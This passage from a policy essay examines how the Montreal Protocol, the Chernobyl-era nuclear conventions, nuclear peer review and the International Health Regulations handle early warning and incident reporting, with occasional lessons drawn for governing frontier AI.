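Benedick rejects the usual story. He testified that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. He called the protocol "preventive action on a global scale", not a response to harm. Grevsmühl and Briday (2023), in *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*, report that many other participants remember it the same way. They also quote the policy scholar Edward Parson, who found all records of the negotiations consistent with the claim that negotiators did not consider the hole. The Americans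 had a tactical reason to leave it out, since the talks might have collapsed if they had rested their case on the hole and researchers had then traced it to natural causes.

Grevsmühl and Briday nevertheless argue that the ozone hole changed the politics, largely through NASA's pictures of it. The original *Nature* paper contained a plain graph and attracted little notice. NASA then turned its satellite readings into coloured maps that showed a hole the size of a continent, and the *New York Times* printed one in black and white in November 1985. Television programmes in the United States and Europe showed animated versions. Watson showed the pictures to delegates informally at the start of the Montreal talks. One delegate compared their effect to that of something a judge has told a jury to disregard: "You can strike it from the record but it's in their brain".

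Watson also told Grundmann that the pictures particularly affected delegates from the European Community, which had been the main opponent of controls. If so, the pictures probably influenced those delegates more in the meeting room than through the European public. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, believes public concern mattered much more than the scientific assessments, but he counted only two reports on the subject in the German press in the weeks before Montreal, compared with eight in the *New York Times* alone. Grevsmühl and Briday concede that coverage was fairly light even in the United States and that nobody can measure the pressure it created.

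The American position also had causes unrelated to the pictures. In early 1987 several members of the Reagan administration, led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, questioned the science and opposed any cut beyond 20 per cent. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) reproduces a memo from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical of regulation. The council estimated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly a hundred times the cost. A further 30 per cent cut would save another 78,700 lives and also looked worthwhile. The State Department worried that if the talks failed, courts would probably force the government to restrict American companies alone. Reagan sided with the State Department that June.

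Both accounts rely heavily on what participants said years later, and the participants were not neutral. A negotiator may like to remember having shown foresight, and a scientist who gave slide shows may overrate their effect. The hole cannot explain the convention or the plan for a conference in 1987, because both came before the *Nature* paper. It may well explain why governments that could not agree on any limits in Vienna accepted a 50 per cent cut thirty months later, since they could set the hole aside as evidence and still be worried by it.

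### What made ozone easier

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with ICI, Atochem and Hoechst the main producers in Europe. This concentration helped the opponents at first, since company executives sat on official delegations. The Americans once came across a European Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. But it also meant that governments had few factories to control. Under Article 16, the protocol came into force once eleven ratifications covered two-thirds of world consumption.

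Substitutes for CFCs were available for at least some uses. The United States had banned CFCs in non-essential aerosol sprays in the late 1970s, and its industry had shown that other propellants worked at a reasonable cost. Opponents still argued that replacements for other uses did not exist or cost too much. The protocol's delayed cuts gave companies several years to find those replacements.

Governments could also track the chemicals they were limiting. Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol required them to report annual production, imports and exports, and scientists could measure the chemicals in the atmosphere. Decades later, such measurements raised suspicions of illegal CFC production in China.

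Frontier AI also has only a few developers, but no obvious substitute would give their customers the same abilities with less danger. Annex A of the Montreal Protocol converts tonnes of different chemicals into one measure of harm to ozone. Regulators can measure the computing power used to train a model, but they have no agreed way to convert it into risk. Governments could copy the scheduled reviews and majority votes of Article 2(9) into an AI treaty, but they would still not know what number to adjust.

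### How far foresight went

Chatham House, a London policy institute, has argued that international regimes come from crises. Ozone is one of the best counterexamples, though only a partial one. Governments agreed to research, meetings and a timetable based on a hypothesis. They agreed to halve CFC consumption after the ozone hole had appeared on television but before scientists had proved its cause.

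Governments agreed to end CFC consumption only after the proof arrived. Scientists were flying instruments through the Antarctic stratosphere while delegates finished the protocol in September 1987. About two weeks after the signing, the scientists announced high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe and other populated regions, and blamed CFCs and halons. The models behind the protocol had underestimated the damage. Scientists also calculated that merely stabilising chlorine levels would make the Antarctic hole permanent, so the protocol's 50 per cent cut was too weak.

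Governments therefore made modest commitments on foresight alone and more demanding ones as evidence of harm accumulated. The early work still mattered a great deal, because governments already had a forum, a common scientific assessment and, from 1987, a rule for tightening the limits by vote. If they had waited for the 1988 findings to start, they would have had to negotiate all of this while CFC production continued to grow.

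## Chernobyl and the two conventions agreed in five months

The ozone treaties dealt with a slow danger, but a reactor accident may leave people in the next country only hours to decide whether to keep children indoors or throw away fresh milk. Before 1986, no worldwide treaty obliged a government to warn them. Within five months of the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, governments adopted one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on emergency assistance. The negotiators started from two sets of guidelines that experts had written after an earlier accident but that governments had mostly not used.

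### Guidelines nobody had to follow

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, but Fischer writes in a history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the accident persuaded nuclear authorities in many countries that a major accident was a real possibility.

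The IAEA tried to draft a multilateral agreement on emergency help in the 1960s but gave up. After Three Mile Island, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the agency to prepare a convention. According to agency lawyers in *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006), a binding treaty seemed desirable but likely to take a long time. The agency therefore first produced advice that negotiators might later turn into a treaty.

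The IAEA gave this advice in two documents. *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (INFCIRC/310, 1984) dealt with questions that can delay foreign help, such as who commands a visiting team, who pays for it and who is liable if it causes damage. *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321, 1985) dealt with warnings. Soviet experts attended the meetings on the second document.

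Three IAEA officials, Collins, Emmerson and Ha-Vinh, later explained in *Intercambio de información y ayuda mutua en casos de emergencia* that governments had been reluctant to turn such advice into formal arrangements because government officials thought guidance was good to have but expected never to need it, so it ended up on library shelves. Eleven European countries did sign agreements with neighbours between 1977 and 1982, but the Soviet Union was not one of the eleven.

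### Three days of silence, then five months of drafting

The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 01:24 on Saturday 26 April 1986, during a test of its backup power supply. Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next afternoon but did not warn other countries. On Monday morning, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant north of Stockholm. The Swedes looked for a leak in their own reactors before tracing the fallout to the Soviet Union. Moscow admitted the accident in a brief statement that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

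| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 May 1986 | The IAEA's Board of Governors asks for two draft treaties |
| 21 July to 15 August | Experts from 62 countries write the drafts in Vienna |
| 26 September | The IAEA's General Conference adopts both, and 50 countries sign at once |
| 27 October | The notification convention enters into force |
| 26 February 1987 | The assistance convention enters into force |

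According to the meeting record in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the hardest argument in Vienna was over whether governments should also report nuclear weapons accidents. Many experts wanted them to, but until the day before the meeting closed, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of such accidents. The compromise was Article 3, under which governments "may notify" others of accidents that the convention does not cover. The five nuclear-weapon states then promised to give notice if such an accident seemed likely to affect a neighbour.

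The two sets of guidelines helped speed up the work, since the Board had told the drafters to take them into account. The subject also helped, because the agreements do not concern the prevention of accidents, as *Nuclear Power Safety* (1988) by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, points out. No government therefore had to close or rebuild a reactor to sign. A convention on nuclear safety itself took until 1994. Governments with nuclear programmes also wanted to restore public confidence quickly, and one delegate told the IAEA conference that Chernobyl had dealt nuclear energy "a near-fatal blow".

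In Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) cite Chernobyl as one case in which disaster made agreement possible on risks that experts had long understood. They also advise governments to draft "off-the-shelf" treaty texts for AI now. The IAEA guidelines are a good precedent, because experts wrote them when governments were not ready for a treaty. But they also show the limits of drafting early, because the Soviet Union stayed silent after the explosion even though it had helped write the guidelines on warnings, which the IAEA had published fifteen months before.

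### What the drafters kept and what they dropped

Section 3.1 of the 1985 guidelines and Article 1 of the notification convention describe the event to be reported in almost the same words. The surrounding provisions differ more (treaty text in Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986).

| | Guidelines, 1985 | Convention, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
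| Status | Advice for agreements between neighbours | Binding on every party |
| Event to report | An actual or potential release that has crossed or might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" | An actual or likely release that has crossed or may cross a border and could have that significance for another state |
| Who receives the warning | Authorities in neighbouring states | All states that may be physically affected, and the IAEA |
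| Practical trigger | The plant's emergency plan alerts outside authorities, and its planning zone crosses a border | None |
| Contact points | On call 24 hours a day, with frequent tests of the lines | On call continuously |
| Joint exercises | Recommended | Not mentioned |

The practical trigger in section 3.3 of the guidelines left little to argue about, because operators draw planning zones on a map before any accident and their emergency plan sets the conditions for alerting outsiders. But it was designed for plants near a border. Chernobyl is hundreds of kilometres from the nearest country outside the Soviet Union, so its planning zone would not have reached one, and section 3.3 would not have required notifying anyone. The 1986 drafters corrected this by extending the duty to notify to any state that might be affected, however distant.

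But they did not replace the trigger, and they left out the advice on practice. Iran's expert wanted the article on agreements between countries to mention advance emergency planning, arguing that a warning is useful only to people who already have a plan. He withdrew the proposal when the American expert objected. Argentina complained that the drafters had neglected the guidelines' chapters on reportable events and joint planning, and asked technical committees to continue the work.

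The assistance convention follows its model more closely. Section 2.1 of the 1984 guidelines put the requesting country in overall charge, while the visiting team's own leader directed its staff and equipment. Article 3 of the convention keeps the same arrangement. Neither text obliges a country to send help, but a party to the convention must promptly answer a request. Parties must also tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could provide. Brazil made the first request in 1987, after scavengers in the city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. The convention could cover an accident so unlike Chernobyl because its drafters had included radiological emergencies of any origin.

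### Who has to report, and who decides

The notification convention places the duty to report an accident on the government with jurisdiction or control over the facility, even if a private company runs it. The government must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the IAEA, the states that are or may be affected. This first message gives the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. The government must then "promptly" provide the further details listed in Article 5, including the assumed cause, the quantity and height of the release, the weather, and any measures to protect people outside the plant. It only has to share the information it has at the time, so incomplete information does not excuse a failure to notify.

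The duty depends on whether a release is likely, whether the material may cross a border, and whether the dose there could be significant. The government that had the accident makes all three judgements. The convention sets no radiation threshold or deadline in hours. A government may also mark its information as confidential. Another party can challenge its conduct through arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but only if neither country opted out of those procedures when it joined.

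Experts pointed out these gaps before the text was final. Italy's representative refused to join the consensus on the convention's scope for this reason. The Swiss representative predicted that countries would interpret "radiological safety significance" very differently, as they had just done with radiation limits after Chernobyl. According to Fischer, one country let people eat strawberries that another rejected. Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed that governments also be required to report any accident serious enough to make them take emergency measures for their own populations.

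Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, maintained that officials had not grasped the scale of the Chernobyl accident or realised that contamination would leave the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). If that was true, the adopted text would not have required a warning until they realised that contamination would cross the border. Under the proposal from Austria, Italy and Switzerland, the evacuation of Pripyat would have required a warning by the afternoon of 27 April, before the alarms at Forsmark. That trigger relies on a government's own decision to move tens of thousands of people, which it can hardly fail to notice.

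Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, called the adopted version "the common denominator that was achievable today". When a reporter asked whether it would have changed anything in April, he answered that an obligation differs from a guideline. The difference matters because a government that breaks a treaty has more to explain than one that ignores a guideline. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, so the duty to notify now covers much of the world.

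Swedish instruments revealed the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and a government that knows its neighbours can measure fallout has a strong reason to report first. Outsiders are much less likely to detect an AI failure inside a developer's computers, so a reporting duty for AI has to rely more on the honesty of whoever files the report, or on inspectors and employees who can contradict it.

### Why utilities began inspecting one another

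A near miss preceded Three Mile Island. In 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut the cooling water. They recognised the problem in time, with the reactor running at low power, but nobody passed a clear warning to the operators in Pennsylvania. The Soviet Union also had precedents for Chernobyl. Fischer mentions accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and in another Chernobyl unit in 1982 that exposed weaknesses in the same reactor type, and a control rod fault that engineers found at a Lithuanian plant in 1983.

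American utilities responded in 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects incident reports from their plants, works out what went wrong and circulates the lessons. It also organises peer reviews, in which a team that includes staff from other utilities watches how a plant operates and reports its weaknesses to the company's management.

Nuclear utilities, unlike most companies, had reason to pay to improve one another's operations, because an accident at one plant could cost all of them. Many plants share a design, so regulators who find a flaw in one reactor may order changes to others. Voters cannot easily tell a careful operator from a careless one. Under US law, the owners of large reactors also share the bill if the damage from an accident at any of them exceeds its owner's insurance. Chernobyl showed that an accident could hurt the industry in other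 countries, even where the technology differed. Italy shut down its nuclear industry afterwards, although it had no Soviet-type reactors.

INPO could do nothing about reactors in other countries. In 1989 operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which extended peer review and the exchange of operating experience to the rest of the world. Its reviews were voluntary at first, and the reports are confidential, which makes managers more willing to admit mistakes but prevents the public from checking whether they correct them.

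Governments had found such exchanges harder to arrange. Fischer recounts that the IAEA's early attempts at a worldwide incident reporting system met resistance, apparently because reports might reveal commercial secrets or make a manufacturer look bad. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency began a trial with its own members in 1980, and the IAEA opened the system to its wider membership in 1983.

Frontier AI developers also share a reputation, since a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. But they would find it harder to copy INPO. Most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing safety lessons. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a rival may learn how a model works from an account of how it failed.

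### A common scale, tested at Fukushima

The conventions required governments to warn one another but gave them no quick way to express how bad an accident was. In 1990 experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency devised the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) to communicate the safety significance of events (IAEA, *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, 2014). Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Three Mile Island is rated 5 and Chernobyl 7.

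Ratings depend on radiation doses and releases, damage inside the plant, and how many safety layers failed. The cause does not matter, so officials can rate an accident of a kind nobody foresaw. They do need a measure of harm, and nuclear specialists had agreed on units of radiation long before 1990. Someone designing a severity scale for AI would need a way to compare, for example, a cyberattack with psychological harm to users.

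The biggest test came on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down. Japan was in contact with the IAEA the same day, far sooner than the Soviet Union had been in 1986. The convention and the agency's round-the-clock emergency centre probably helped, but the comparison overstates their effect, since television stations were broadcasting the disaster live and Japan could not have hidden it.

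Foreign governments soon wanted more than notification. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for more detailed information. On 16 March the United States told its citizens to stay at least 80 kilometres from the plant, while Japan had ordered people out of a 20-kilometre zone. Both governments knew about the accident but disagreed about how bad it could get.

The severity scale did not settle that disagreement. Japanese regulators first rated the accident a 4, raised it to 5 on 18 March and reached 7 only on 12 April, although most of the radioactive material had escaped in the first weeks. France's nuclear regulator had called it a 6 by 15 March. Under INES, the country where an accident happens assigns the rating, and officials at Fukushima could not measure the release properly while the plant had no power. Level 7 also has no upper limit, so Fukushima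 got the same rating as Chernobyl even though, by the estimates of the time, it had released about a tenth as much radioactive material. Many people took the two accidents to be equally bad.

The wording that had troubled the Italians and the Swiss also came up again. In April the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), discharged about 11,500 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the Pacific to make room for more dangerous water. South Korea complained that it had received no warning. Japanese officials did not expect significant harm across borders, and the convention left that judgement to Japan.

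TEPCO was a member of WANO, but peer review either missed the plant's weak protection against tsunamis or didn't lead the company to fix it. In September 2011 the IAEA's members adopted an action plan that asked the agency to analyse emergencies and forecast how they might develop, as well as pass on what governments told it. That gave other countries an assessment besides the affected government's own, although the agency still depends heavily on that government's data. Health officials had by then tried another way of limiting governments' discretion, through rules that also had to cover diseases nobody had yet named.

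## The International Health Regulations and the reporting of unknown diseases

Health officials need to be able to warn one another about threats that are not on any list. The International Health Regulations, a treaty run by the World Health Organization (WHO), require a government to ask four questions about any worrying event and to notify WHO within 24 hours if at least two answers are yes. Governments have been better at reporting events this way than at acting on the reports.

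### Ten years of revision and one epidemic

The previous Regulations dated from 1969 and eventually required reports of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. A government that found a new and deadly infection had no duty to report it. Governments also had reason to hide the listed diseases. After India reported plague in 1994, airlines cancelled flights and several countries restricted Indian goods, which cost India well over a billion dollars by common estimates.

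In 1995 WHO's members asked for a revision of the regulations. Staff first tried having countries report syndromes, such as fever with bleeding, but dropped the idea after a field trial. They then worked on criteria for judging any event. Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues (2007) explain in *Global Public Health Security* that officials needed an algorithm to recognise an international emergency once the duty to report covered any such emergency rather than three diseases. The Pacific Public Health Surveillance Network (PPHSN) later put online an undated early version, *Proposed Draft Decision Instrument for Assessment of Public Health Emergencies* (2017), which already contains the four questions. A PPHSN worksheet from about 2003 had officials try the draft on invented events, including an outbreak of leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, in a park popular with tourists.

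Governments felt little urgency to adopt any of this until severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared. The disease emerged in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to WHO until February 2003. The delay broke no rule because SARS was not one of the three listed diseases. The virus reached more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800 people. David Heymann of WHO later described SARS as a powerful reason for stronger global rules, according to the National Academies' *Infectious Disease Movement in a Borderless World* (2010).

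WHO's members set up a negotiating group in 2003. In early 2005 the WHO draft already applied the questions to events "irrespective of etiology" (whatever their cause), while experts were still reviewing which diseases to name. That May, governments adopted the new Regulations, which entered into force in June 2007 (Andraghetti, 2011, *International Health Regulations (IHR) Surveillance and next steps*).

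The revision began eight years before SARS, but governments did not finish it until two years after the epidemic. SARS gave them a reason to agree on a text that specialists had been drafting for years, much as Chernobyl did for the nuclear guidelines. The revision might have passed without SARS, but eight years of slow progress suggest that it would not have passed soon.

### The four questions

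The decision instrument is in Annex 2 of the Regulations. In the current text, printed in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), it works like this:

1. If officials find even one case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a type of influenza new to humans, the government must notify WHO.
2. If an event involves cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, a haemorrhagic fever such as Ebola, or a disease of special regional concern, officials go on to the four questions. They do the same for any other event that might matter internationally, including one with an unknown cause.
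3. They ask whether the event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.
4. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Otherwise it does not notify yet, and officials reassess when they know more.

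Eleven of the sixteen possible sets of answers to the four yes-or-no questions lead to a notification, so the rule favours reporting. Officials answer the four questions with the help of eleven more detailed ones, and a yes to any detailed question is enough for a yes to the main question it falls under. For example, the impact counts as serious if there are many cases for that place and season, the event could have a large impact later, or the country needs outside help. Enquiries from foreign officials or the international press are enough for a yes to the question about travel and trade.

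None of the four questions mentions a germ. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) notes that the treaty defines disease as any illness that could harm people, whatever its source. The United States had reported 24 events by the end of 2011. Half of them involved influenza, but *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* also lists an oil spill and contaminated heparin, a blood-thinning drug.

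The 24 hours for reporting start when officials finish their assessment, not when they learn of the event. Annex 1 says countries should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, which makes 72 hours in all. India, Malaysia, New Zealand, Russia and the United States proposed writing a 48-hour limit into the reporting duty (WHO, 2023). The final text has no such limit, so a government can put off its deadline by continuing to assess. Anyone who sets a reporting threshold for AI incidents also has to decide when the time limit starts.

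### An unexplained pneumonia cluster

Suppose a hospital in a large port city admits nine people with severe pneumonia in two weeks. Tests for influenza and the other usual causes come back negative. Two of the patients are nurses. Nobody has died, and none of the patients has recently been abroad. Officials have not confirmed any of the four diseases that are always notifiable, so they go through the questions.

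| Question | Grounds for yes | Grounds for no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Hospital staff are ill, and the agent might cause an epidemic | Nine cases are few for a large city in winter, and nobody has died |
| Is it unusual or unexpected? | The cause is unknown | Doctors often fail to identify the cause of a pneumonia, and more tests are under way |
| Could it spread abroad? | Many travellers pass through the port | No patient has travelled, and no other country has reported similar cases |
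| Could it bring travel or trade restrictions? | SARS did, and foreign reporters are already calling | No government has proposed any |

Officials could disagree on all four of the annex's questions, with a cautious one answering yes and a sceptical one answering no. The cautious official has the better case, since the annex gives infections among health staff as an example of serious impact and an unknown agent as an example of an unusual event. Two yes answers are enough to require notification. But the examples are not binding, and the sceptic can argue that the agent may be a known one that the laboratory has not yet identified.

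Governments have since narrowed this room for argument slightly. The 2005 wording, reproduced in WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* (2008), covered events of unknown cause in general. The amended version names clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause. Officials now clearly have to apply the questions to such a cluster, but they can still answer no. Under the amended version, a government that lacks the information to answer "should", rather than "may", keep WHO informed and consult it.

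### How consistently officials answer

Every country must have a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten short fictitious events to 193 of these offices in the winter of 2009-10, and 142 replied. For each event, these offices answered the four questions and said whether they should notify WHO. Seven public health experts judged the same events, and the study used their answer as the standard if at least five agreed.

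The experts thought five events required notification, including a case of wild polio, arsenic in drinking water and a pneumonia outbreak that had killed health workers. A median of 82 per cent of the offices agreed on these. The experts would not have reported four others, including a moderate rise in dengue and an accident that caused blast and burn injuries. A median of only 51 per cent of the offices agreed on those, about what random guessing would produce. The experts disagreed with each other about the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals.

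Almost two-thirds of the offices broke the two-yes rule at least once, and together they broke it in 15 per cent of all assessments, while the experts never did. The offices would have reported fewer events than their own answers required. This discretion did little harm, because following the rule strictly would have produced more false alarms without catching significantly more of the events that mattered.

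The offices disagreed most about the risk of international spread. In the pneumonia case, for example, they readily called the outbreak serious and unusual but could not agree on whether it was likely to cross a border. Haustein and colleagues suggest clearer definitions and more worked examples. They also note that the broad wording allows the instrument to cover threats nobody has foreseen, so tighter definitions would reduce that coverage.

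Ten invented events are too few to measure accuracy well. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) used 175 real events from a list of infections that had emerged since 1940. An investigator applied the four questions to them using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not see those decisions, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

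| | Of international concern | Not of international concern |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator would have notified | 44 | 80 |
| Investigator would not have notified | 2 | 49 |

The investigator identified 44 of the 46 events that mattered, or 96 per cent, but nearly two-thirds of the notifications would have been false alarms. That is acceptable when a missed epidemic could do far more harm than an unnecessary enquiry, provided that WHO receives few enough notifications to examine them all. The investigator's judgements of seriousness matched the experts' later view only half the time, no better than chance. Judgements about international spread, the question on which the offices had disagreed most, matched 81 per cent of the time.

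Both studies tested judgement on paper, without pressure from ministers or airlines. WHO funded the first, and two WHO staff helped write it. Haustein and colleagues also cite a WHO audit that found focal points were "not yet a major source of early information". If officials can recognise a notifiable event in a survey but seldom report one early, the instrument is probably not the obstacle.

### Why governments hesitate

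Some of the delay is bureaucratic. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 133 focal points, and 89 per cent of those that answered thought the 24-hour deadline was reasonable. But 40 per cent needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* requires approval from the health ministry even for the four diseases that are always notifiable, though still within 24 hours of confirmation.

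Fear of the consequences is harder to remove. In the same survey, 28 per cent of the offices worried that telling WHO early would attract needless media attention, and 18 per cent worried about needless restrictions on travel or trade. Another 42 per cent chose none of the listed worries. These figures probably understate the problem, because the respondents were health officials answering a survey for WHO, and ministers responsible for tourism and exports have more to lose.

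Governments have reason to fear that reporting an outbreak will lead to travel bans. WHO can recommend that other countries keep their borders open, but the Regulations define its recommendations as "non-binding advice". During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, dozens of governments imposed travel restrictions that WHO had advised against. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly identified and reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government that saw this might well delay its next report to run more tests.

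As a partial remedy, the drafters stopped relying only on the affected government. WHO may act on reports from other sources, including the press, and ask the government to verify them. The government has 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever information it has. If the government refuses to cooperate, WHO can share what it knows with other countries. Governments must also, as far as practicable, report infected travellers and contaminated goods arriving from elsewhere. Under the nuclear notification convention, by contrast, the government that had the accident decides whether the duty to warn applies.

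This second channel worked in November 2023, when news media and ProMED, an online disease alert service, reported undiagnosed pneumonia among children in northern China. WHO formally asked China for details (Science Media Centre Spain, *Reactions to WHO statement on outbreaks of childhood pneumonia in northern China*, 2023). China replied within about a day that it had found known infections and no new pathogen. The false alarm did little harm. Scientists quoted in Daily Sabah's *Scientists urge caution amid fears over China pneumonia reports* had already thought ordinary infections more likely, because many countries had seen these infections rise after lifting COVID-19 restrictions.

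### Ebola in 2014 and an alarm with one setting

After a country notifies WHO of an event, the director-general must decide whether it is a "public health emergency of international concern", the formal alarm under the Regulations. The director-general first consults the affected country and takes advice from a committee of outside experts. The decision is yes or no, and until 2025 there was no higher or lower level of alarm. An outbreak that caused wide concern but fell just short of the definition therefore had the same formal status as one that caused no concern.

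WHO learned in March 2014 that Ebola was spreading in Guinea. By June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was calling the epidemic out of control. The director-general, Margaret Chan, did not declare an emergency until 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people, mostly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

Ebola was a known disease listed by name in Annex 2, so uncertainty about the threat does not explain the delay. The Associated Press later published internal documents in which WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. The same fears discourage governments from notifying the WHO. Officials have reason to wait until they are sure when an alarm has no intermediate levels and people expect it to hurt the countries it concerns.

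An earlier declaration might not have brought help sooner, because it would not have obliged anyone to send it. But the largest foreign deployments came after the August declaration. Weak health systems in the three countries also contributed. The encyclopaedia article *International Health Regulations* summarises seven major reviews of the epidemic, which attributed much of the slow response to poor compliance with the Regulations and described countries' assessments of their own capacities as inadequate.

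### COVID-19, when the alarm came first

COVID-19 began as the kind of event the 2005 drafters had in mind. ProMED sent an alert about undiagnosed pneumonia in Hubei province on 30 December 2019, and the next day the health authority in Wuhan, the provincial capital, acknowledged a cluster of cases with no known cause. WHO picked up these public reports and asked China for verification on 1 January. China supplied information on 3 January, roughly a day late under the 24-hour rule. For most of January, Chinese officials released too little information about how easily the virus spread between people.

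The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to advise declaring an emergency. Its members also suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on 30 January, when countries outside China had confirmed fewer than 100 cases. A week's delay matters with a virus that spreads this fast, but the declaration still came while most countries had few or no known infections.

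Many governments did little in response to the warning. An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO called February 2020 a lost month, in which most countries waited to see what would happen instead of preparing hospitals and tracing contacts. By 11 March, when Tedros first called the outbreak a pandemic, countries had reported about 118,000 cases. Ministers and journalists reacted strongly to the word "pandemic", although it had no legal meaning under the Regulations at the time.

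Chatham House describes the global response to COVID-19 as reactive improvisation. China and New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus, New Zealand with early success, while Sweden relied mostly on voluntary measures. WHO could not enforce its advice, and governments competed for vaccines. Official counts put the deaths at more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths following the pandemic range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million.

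WHO could cite governments' legal duty to report, and it had a contact office in nearly every country, a verification procedure and an emergency committee. It used all of these in January, so Chatham House goes too far in concluding that there were no institutional foundations to build on. But when WHO declared an emergency, the Regulations did not require other governments to act. Governments received advice, and each could decide for itself what to do.

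### What the preparedness scores missed

After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation, in which foreign and national experts together score a country's readiness for health emergencies. The evaluation includes laws, laboratories, surveillance, reporting, emergency operations and communication with the public. In October 2019, the separate Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second among 195 countries. Both later had far more COVID-19 deaths per person than many lower-ranked countries.

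The pattern extended beyond these two cases. In a 2022 *Lancet* paper, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. Other differences between countries may explain this, but a role for trust is plausible because vaccination and isolation depend on people's willingness to cooperate.

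Defenders of the scores reply that the comparison was unfair. Countries with good laboratories detect more of their deaths, and rich countries, which score well, also have older populations. Ledesma and colleagues addressed both problems in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023 by using estimates of excess deaths and adjusting for age. They found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had fewer deaths. This does not settle the dispute, because some of the researchers had worked on the Index and estimates of excess deaths are rough for countries with poor records.

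The scores measured what a government could do, and no score can guarantee that its leaders will do it. Anyone who uses such a score to decide whether a country is safe therefore needs to know how its leaders are likely to behave, as well as how many laboratories it has. Exercises can test some of this. According to WHO's *JADE 2019 report*, an exercise that year checked whether the registered contact details worked and had national offices assess events using Annex 2. But it tested the officials who notify, who were not the ones who hesitated in February 2020.

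### The rules in late 2026

Governments amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The main addition is a "pandemic emergency", a level of alert above the existing one. It applies when a communicable disease is spreading widely or is likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and requires a stronger international response. The amendments did not add an intermediate alert below the existing level, so officials facing doubts like those of early 2014 or mid-January 2020 would still have none to use.

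Each country must also name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. Anema and colleagues found that a focal point can contact WHO but depends on other offices for information and permission, and a national authority may help with this problem. Countries still do not have to follow WHO's recommendations.

The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, and its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. Under the Regulations, an amendment does not apply to a country that rejects it in time, so the United States can be bound by the older text at most. The practical loss is serious because American laboratories and disease specialists have helped investigate outbreaks around the world. However, Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that some observers thought the American absence may have made the remaining delegations more constructive in the 2025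 pandemic talks.

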